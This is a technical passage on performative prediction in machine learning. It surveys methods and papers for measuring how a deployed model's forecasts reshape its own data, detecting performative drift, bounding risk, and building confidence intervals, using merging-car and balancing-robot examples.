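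The ratio is informative only while the module changes by much more than the sampling error. Suppose retraining has settled, and the forecast moves only because each round records different cars. After a forecast that happens to be too high, the next one is usually lower, so consecutive changes tend to have opposite signs even without feedback. A line fitted to pairs of consecutive changes then has a slope of about −(1 − q)/2. The slope is about −0.5 when there is no feedback (q = 0) and about −0.25 when q = 0.5, so in the second case the estimate has the wrong sign.

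The engineers can avoid this error by regressing each forecast on the previous forecast, instead of each change on the previous change. The slope then approaches q, with a standard error of about √((1 − q²)/T) after T rounds. For q = 0.5, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 75 rounds, or almost a year and a half of weekly retraining.

Traffic that changes for other reasons distorts both estimates. If the 10 in 10 + qθ rises by 0.1 m/s per round, the forecast eventually rises by 0.1/(1 − q) per round, which is 0.2 m/s for q = 0.5 and 0.067 m/s for q = −0.5. In both cases, each change equals the one before it, so their ratio is 1 and the feedback seems close to becoming unstable.

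With several parameters, the ratio also depends on the direction of the change the engineers tried. In the two-lane example, an error that both forecasts share grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, while equal and opposite errors shrink to 0.6 times their size and switch sign. If the forecasts start at 11.01 and 9.01 m/s, the errors are almost exactly opposite and the first few ratios are close to −0.6. The shared error starts at 0.01 m/s and grows every round, but it accounts for most of the change only from the eleventh retraining onwards.

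### Testing a new version on old recordings

Engineers who know ε can work out how far to trust a test on recordings made with the old version. DPR(old, new), which the test estimates, and PR(new) are averages of the same loss over two different distributions. If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data, then

|PR(new) − DPR(old, new)| ≤ L_z·W₁(D(new), D(old)) ≤ L_zε‖new − old‖.

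The first step follows from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, and the second from the definition of ε. With L_z = 2, ε = 0.3 and a parameter change of 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.06. If the new version has an expected loss of 0.20 on the old version's data, its performative risk is between 0.14 and 0.26. A finite test set adds sampling error, which is about 0.04 at 95% confidence for 1,000 independent recordings with losses between 0 and 1.

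In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) use this idea to search for the performatively optimal module. A general search method would use only the measured risk of each deployed version, so its bound on a new version's risk would also have to include L_θ, the most the loss can change per unit change in the parameters. If L_θ is 5, the margin in the example grows from 0.06 to (5 + 0.6) × 0.1 = 0.56. Reusing the recordings removes L_θ from the margin, because engineers can calculate the new version's loss on them directly.

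They can also reject some versions without deploying them. If a version at a distance of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.5 on the old data, its performative risk is at least 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32, which is worse than a running version's risk of 0.2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a search based on such bounds approaches the optimum even if the performative risk is not convex, but in the worst case the number of deployments grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

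The bound can be very loose. When the merging car's engineers changed the forecast from 16 m/s to 18 m/s, feedback raised the loss ½(y − θ)² by 0.5. If no forecast is wrong by more than 10 m/s, L_z is 10 and the bound on the rise is 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 10.

Some losses have no finite L_z. If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a tiny change in a car's path can change the loss from 0 to 1. Engineers would then need a sensitivity measured in total variation, like the one Mahrous and Di Pietro use for coverage.

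### Why a few deployments cannot bound ε

Each pair of deployed versions gives one ratio of the shift in the data to the change in the parameters. With enough data, this ratio is a lower bound on ε, but another pair could have a larger ratio. For example, with the planner for which traffic slows from 12 to 8 m/s as the forecast rises from 9.5 to 10.5 m/s, forecasts of 7, 8 and 9 m/s all lead to traffic at 12 m/s. Testing only those three forecasts would suggest that ε is 0, although it is 4.

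Small samples cause the opposite error. Chance alone typically makes the average speeds of two groups of 100 cars differ by about 0.2 m/s. If the two forecasts differed by 0.1 m/s, the engineers would estimate ε at about 2 even if drivers ignored the forecasts.

An upper limit therefore requires an assumption about versions that nobody has deployed. For the balancing robot, this assumption came from the laws of motion. The engineers might assume that other drivers respond linearly, but they can test that only for the forecasts they try. The limit can also change as a fleet grows. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that for a traffic forecasting app, ε is roughly proportional to the number of users. If drivers adapt to automated cars in general, an estimate from 20 test cars could be far too low for a fleet of 20,000.

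### Telling performative drift from other drift

Before measuring how strong the feedback is, engineers may want to know whether there is any. Software that monitors data streams can raise an alarm when the data change, which specialists call concept drift, but the alarm doesn't identify the cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, use the term performative drift for changes that a model's own predictions cause. Their detection method, CheckerBoard, is an experiment:

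1. The engineers divide the range of an input feature into regions. They replace the model's predictions with fixed labels that alternate between regions, like the squares of a checkerboard.
2. After a set number of instances, such as 1,000, they swap the labels.
3. For each class, they compare the first and last 100 instances of every such trial. They record how the frequency of correctly labelled instances changed, and do the same for wrongly labelled ones.
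4. A Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another, compares the two sets of changes.

Because the labels keep swapping, an external change should usually affect both sets alike. The method can fail if a cluster of instances drifts from one region to the next during a trial.

The main tests used artificial streams of 100,000 instances, with 50 runs per setting. The strength of the feedback, σ, is the amount by which one prediction changes the weight of similar instances in the stream. Two of the additional experiments gave these detection rates:

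| Strength of feedback, σ | Self-defeating feedback | Self-fulfilling feedback in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method could not distinguish the weakest feedback from none. Without feedback, its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the experiments. The paper describes this as low, but the significance level was 1% for each class, so the test seems poorly calibrated.

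CheckerBoard also has to detect the feedback early. Detection became less reliable when a quarter of the instances went to a classifier that itself shifted the data, because the data soon reached a stable state. A performatively stable module can strongly influence its data without causing drift.

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared their method, CheckerBoard, with two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which monitored the features, did better than CheckerBoard when paired with the data-shifting classifier, but it cannot separate performative drift from other drift. DDM, which monitors the error rate, detected nothing because the feedback did not make the classifier's errors more frequent. Engineers who monitor only a module's error could therefore miss self-fulfilling feedback.

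CheckerBoard detected all but the weakest feedback almost every time on public water quality and loan datasets with added feedback. It failed at every feedback strength on credit card records, where only 0.172% of instances were fraudulent. Rare hazards on the road could cause the same problem. A car also cannot safely act on deliberately wrong labels, although engineers could instead add a small offset to its forecasts and alternate its sign.

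Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl later tried to reverse the drift (*Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, 2025). They trained a neural network on data from before and after the first shift to map shifted data back to the original distribution. In a simulation with credit records, an unchanged classifier kept pushing the data in the same direction. After ten rounds, its accuracy was 63.2% on the shifted data and 67.5% on the mapped data, while a classifier retrained on fresh labels reached 71.4%. When retraining changed the direction of the drift every round, the mapping helped less, raising accuracy from 63.4% to 65.8%.

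*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) questions drift detection more generally. A detector compares two stretches of data, so its result depends on where engineers divide them. If an average rises steadily from 0 to 10, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5. Engineers can rarely check the alarms either, because they rarely have a record of when the world changed. Better predictions are weak evidence that a detector works, since frequent alarms also trigger frequent retraining on recent data, which can itself improve predictions. On a standard electricity dataset, a simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time without a detector and 82.4% with the detector DDM, but repeating the last observed label was right 84.8% of the time.

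Performative drift is easier to verify in one respect, because engineers can change the module they suspect of causing it and check whether the data change in response.

### When the world drifts as well

Lee and Zrnic model data that change for both reasons. In round t, the distribution is

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t.

P_t describes the data that do not react to the module, and α_t is their share of the data. Each round now has its own optimal module and its own stable module, which retraining would leave unchanged if the outside world stopped changing. To measure how well engineers track the stable module, Lee and Zrnic subtract its performative risk from the deployed module's in each round and call the sum of these differences the performative stability regret. The corresponding regret for optimality uses each round's optimal module instead.

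One round of retraining multiplies the distance from the current stable module by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/γ, so convergence is easier when some of the data do not react to the forecast. For example, suppose the mean speed is 10 − 1.2θ. If half of the recorded drivers never react to the forecast, the gain shrinks in magnitude from −1.2 to −0.6, and retraining converges.

Changes in the unaffected drivers' speed can also move the stable forecast. Suppose these drivers make up half of the traffic and their mean speed rises by 0.08 m/s per round, while the other half average −1 + 1.2θ, so the retraining gain is 0.6. The stable forecast then rises by 0.1 m/s per round, and the retrained forecast trails it by 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 m/s. If the reacting half average 10 − 1.2θ instead, the gain is −0.6, the stable forecast rises by only 0.025 m/s per round, and the lag is 0.016 m/s.

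Lee and Zrnic prove that the stability regret is at most

[L/(1 − g)]·(initial distance + total distance that the stable module travels).

Here g is the largest contraction factor, which must be below 1, and L is the most the performative risk can change per unit change in the parameters. If the stable module's movements shrink toward zero, the average regret per round also goes to zero, so retraining eventually keeps up. Under steady drift, as in the merging example, the lag stays bounded but never disappears.

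In their simulation with 30,000 credit records, retraining did best with a quickly shrinking share when the outside distribution jumped at random. If that distribution stayed fixed, retraining did better the longer its share remained large.

Lee and Zrnic track the optimal module by comparing the measured risks of two slightly different versions, each deployed to half of the population. If the performative risk is convex in every round, the regret after T rounds is on the order of d√T·(1 + total distance the optimal module moves), where d is the number of parameters. Because this guarantee weakens as d grows, it is of little use for a network with millions of weights.

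The mixture also requires the drivers who react to respond the same way every round. Snow would probably change how drivers respond to a merging car, and the formula does not cover that change.

### Confidence intervals for a retrained module

Even without outside drift, errors carried over from earlier rounds make a retrained module less certain than its latest fit suggests. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, separate these errors from the new sampling error. If θ_t is the module that unlimited data would have given and θ̂_t is the fitted one, then

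θ̂_{t+1} − θ_{t+1} = [θ̂_{t+1} − G(θ̂_t)] + [G(θ̂_t) − G(θ_t)].

The first bracket is the new sampling error. The second is the effect of the previous error on the new data. For the merging car, with n cars per round and a standard deviation of σ, the variance V_t of the forecast follows

V_{t+1} = σ²/n + q²V_t.

With σ = 2 m/s, n = 100 and q = 0.9, the long-run standard deviation is 0.46 m/s, but the estimate from the latest fit alone is 0.2 m/s. A standard 95% interval based on that estimate would contain the stable forecast only about 61% of the time. Gao and colleagues also found in their experiments that interval coverage was much too low, even after repeated retraining.

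A correct interval requires an estimate of how the data respond near the current module. They obtain it by deploying slightly altered versions and estimating ∇ log p_θ(z), which also appears in the gradient term that retraining ignores. The same estimate gives the local retraining gain:

∇G(θ) = −H⁻¹·E[∇ℓ(z; G(θ))·∇ log p_θ(z)ᵀ], with z drawn from D(θ).

H is the curvature matrix of the expected loss at G(θ). For the merging car with normally distributed speeds, the formula gives q. Engineers can therefore estimate the gain without waiting for several rounds of retraining, but only near versions they have deployed. An interval for the stable module must also allow for the distance exact retraining would still have to cover, and engineers again need a limit on the gain to bound that distance.

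The framework extends an earlier paper with the same main title, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), from full retraining to gradient steps. It also combines labelled data with predictions on unlabelled data, which could help a robotics team that has many images but few motion-capture labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, ordinary repeated retraining has the smallest large-sample variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve.

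### Changing the data and learning from them

These intervals assume that engineers draw a new sample from the population that reacts. In practice, they may test a module in one city and then release it nationwide. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much worse a module can do outside its training sample when the sample, the wider population or both react.

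Their bounds depend on m/n, the share of sampled units whose data change after deployment. The guarantee weakens as this share grows, which they describe as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the sampled units behave as predicted while the population does the opposite. For example, drivers in the test city might slow down as forecast while drivers elsewhere speed up.

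Retraining on the same reacting sample can make this worse. Let L_a be the maximum change in the best-fitting module per unit shift in the data. If ε(1 + L_a) is below 1, the feedback term stays bounded however often the engineers retrain, but if it is above 1, the term grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with records of 60,147 German job seekers, of whom 1,816 changed at least one feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's loss in the original population exceeds its training loss by at most 0.3. This is a weak guarantee, since a model that predicts 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69. Some of the 1,816 probably changed for reasons unrelated to any prediction, which would make the bound looser than necessary.

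They advise using the first model, because it has the tightest guarantee, and using the later rounds to estimate the response rate. But the model with the tightest guarantee does not always have the smallest error. In the merging example with q = 0.5, the first forecast of 16 m/s is 2 m/s too low, and retraining on traffic that responds the same way everywhere steadily reduces that error.

The response rate is also harder to observe on a road than at an employment agency. The agency can compare the same person before and after a prediction, but each merge happens only once, so engineers cannot count how many drivers would have behaved differently. For camera images, the main theorem would also require an impractical number of recordings, as the original finite-sample theorem for retraining did.

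Feedback does not always make generalization harder. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) gives a traffic example in which the flexibility of the model family matters less than it would without feedback.

### What a physical test would require

None of these studies reports a trial on a physical control loop. The balancing robot would be an easy first test because its engineers can calculate the expected result in advance. With a = 1.1 and bk = 0.2, changing an artificial offset in the camera's estimate from −0.5 to +0.5 degrees should move the average lean by 2 degrees in the opposite direction. The engineers could choose the offset at random for each run, discard the first 44 steps and compare the average lean under each offset. A clearly different result would mean that their model of the loop is wrong, along with any ε calculated from it.

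For the merging car, the engineers could randomly assign one of two slightly different forecasts to each drive. Weather and roadworks would then affect both groups equally. But if other drivers learn what to expect from the fleet as a whole, both groups meet drivers with the same habits, and the comparison measures only the immediate reaction. To measure the slower change in habits, the engineers would have to assign forecasts to whole towns rather than individual drives. With ten towns, they would have about ten independent observations, however many merges they recorded.
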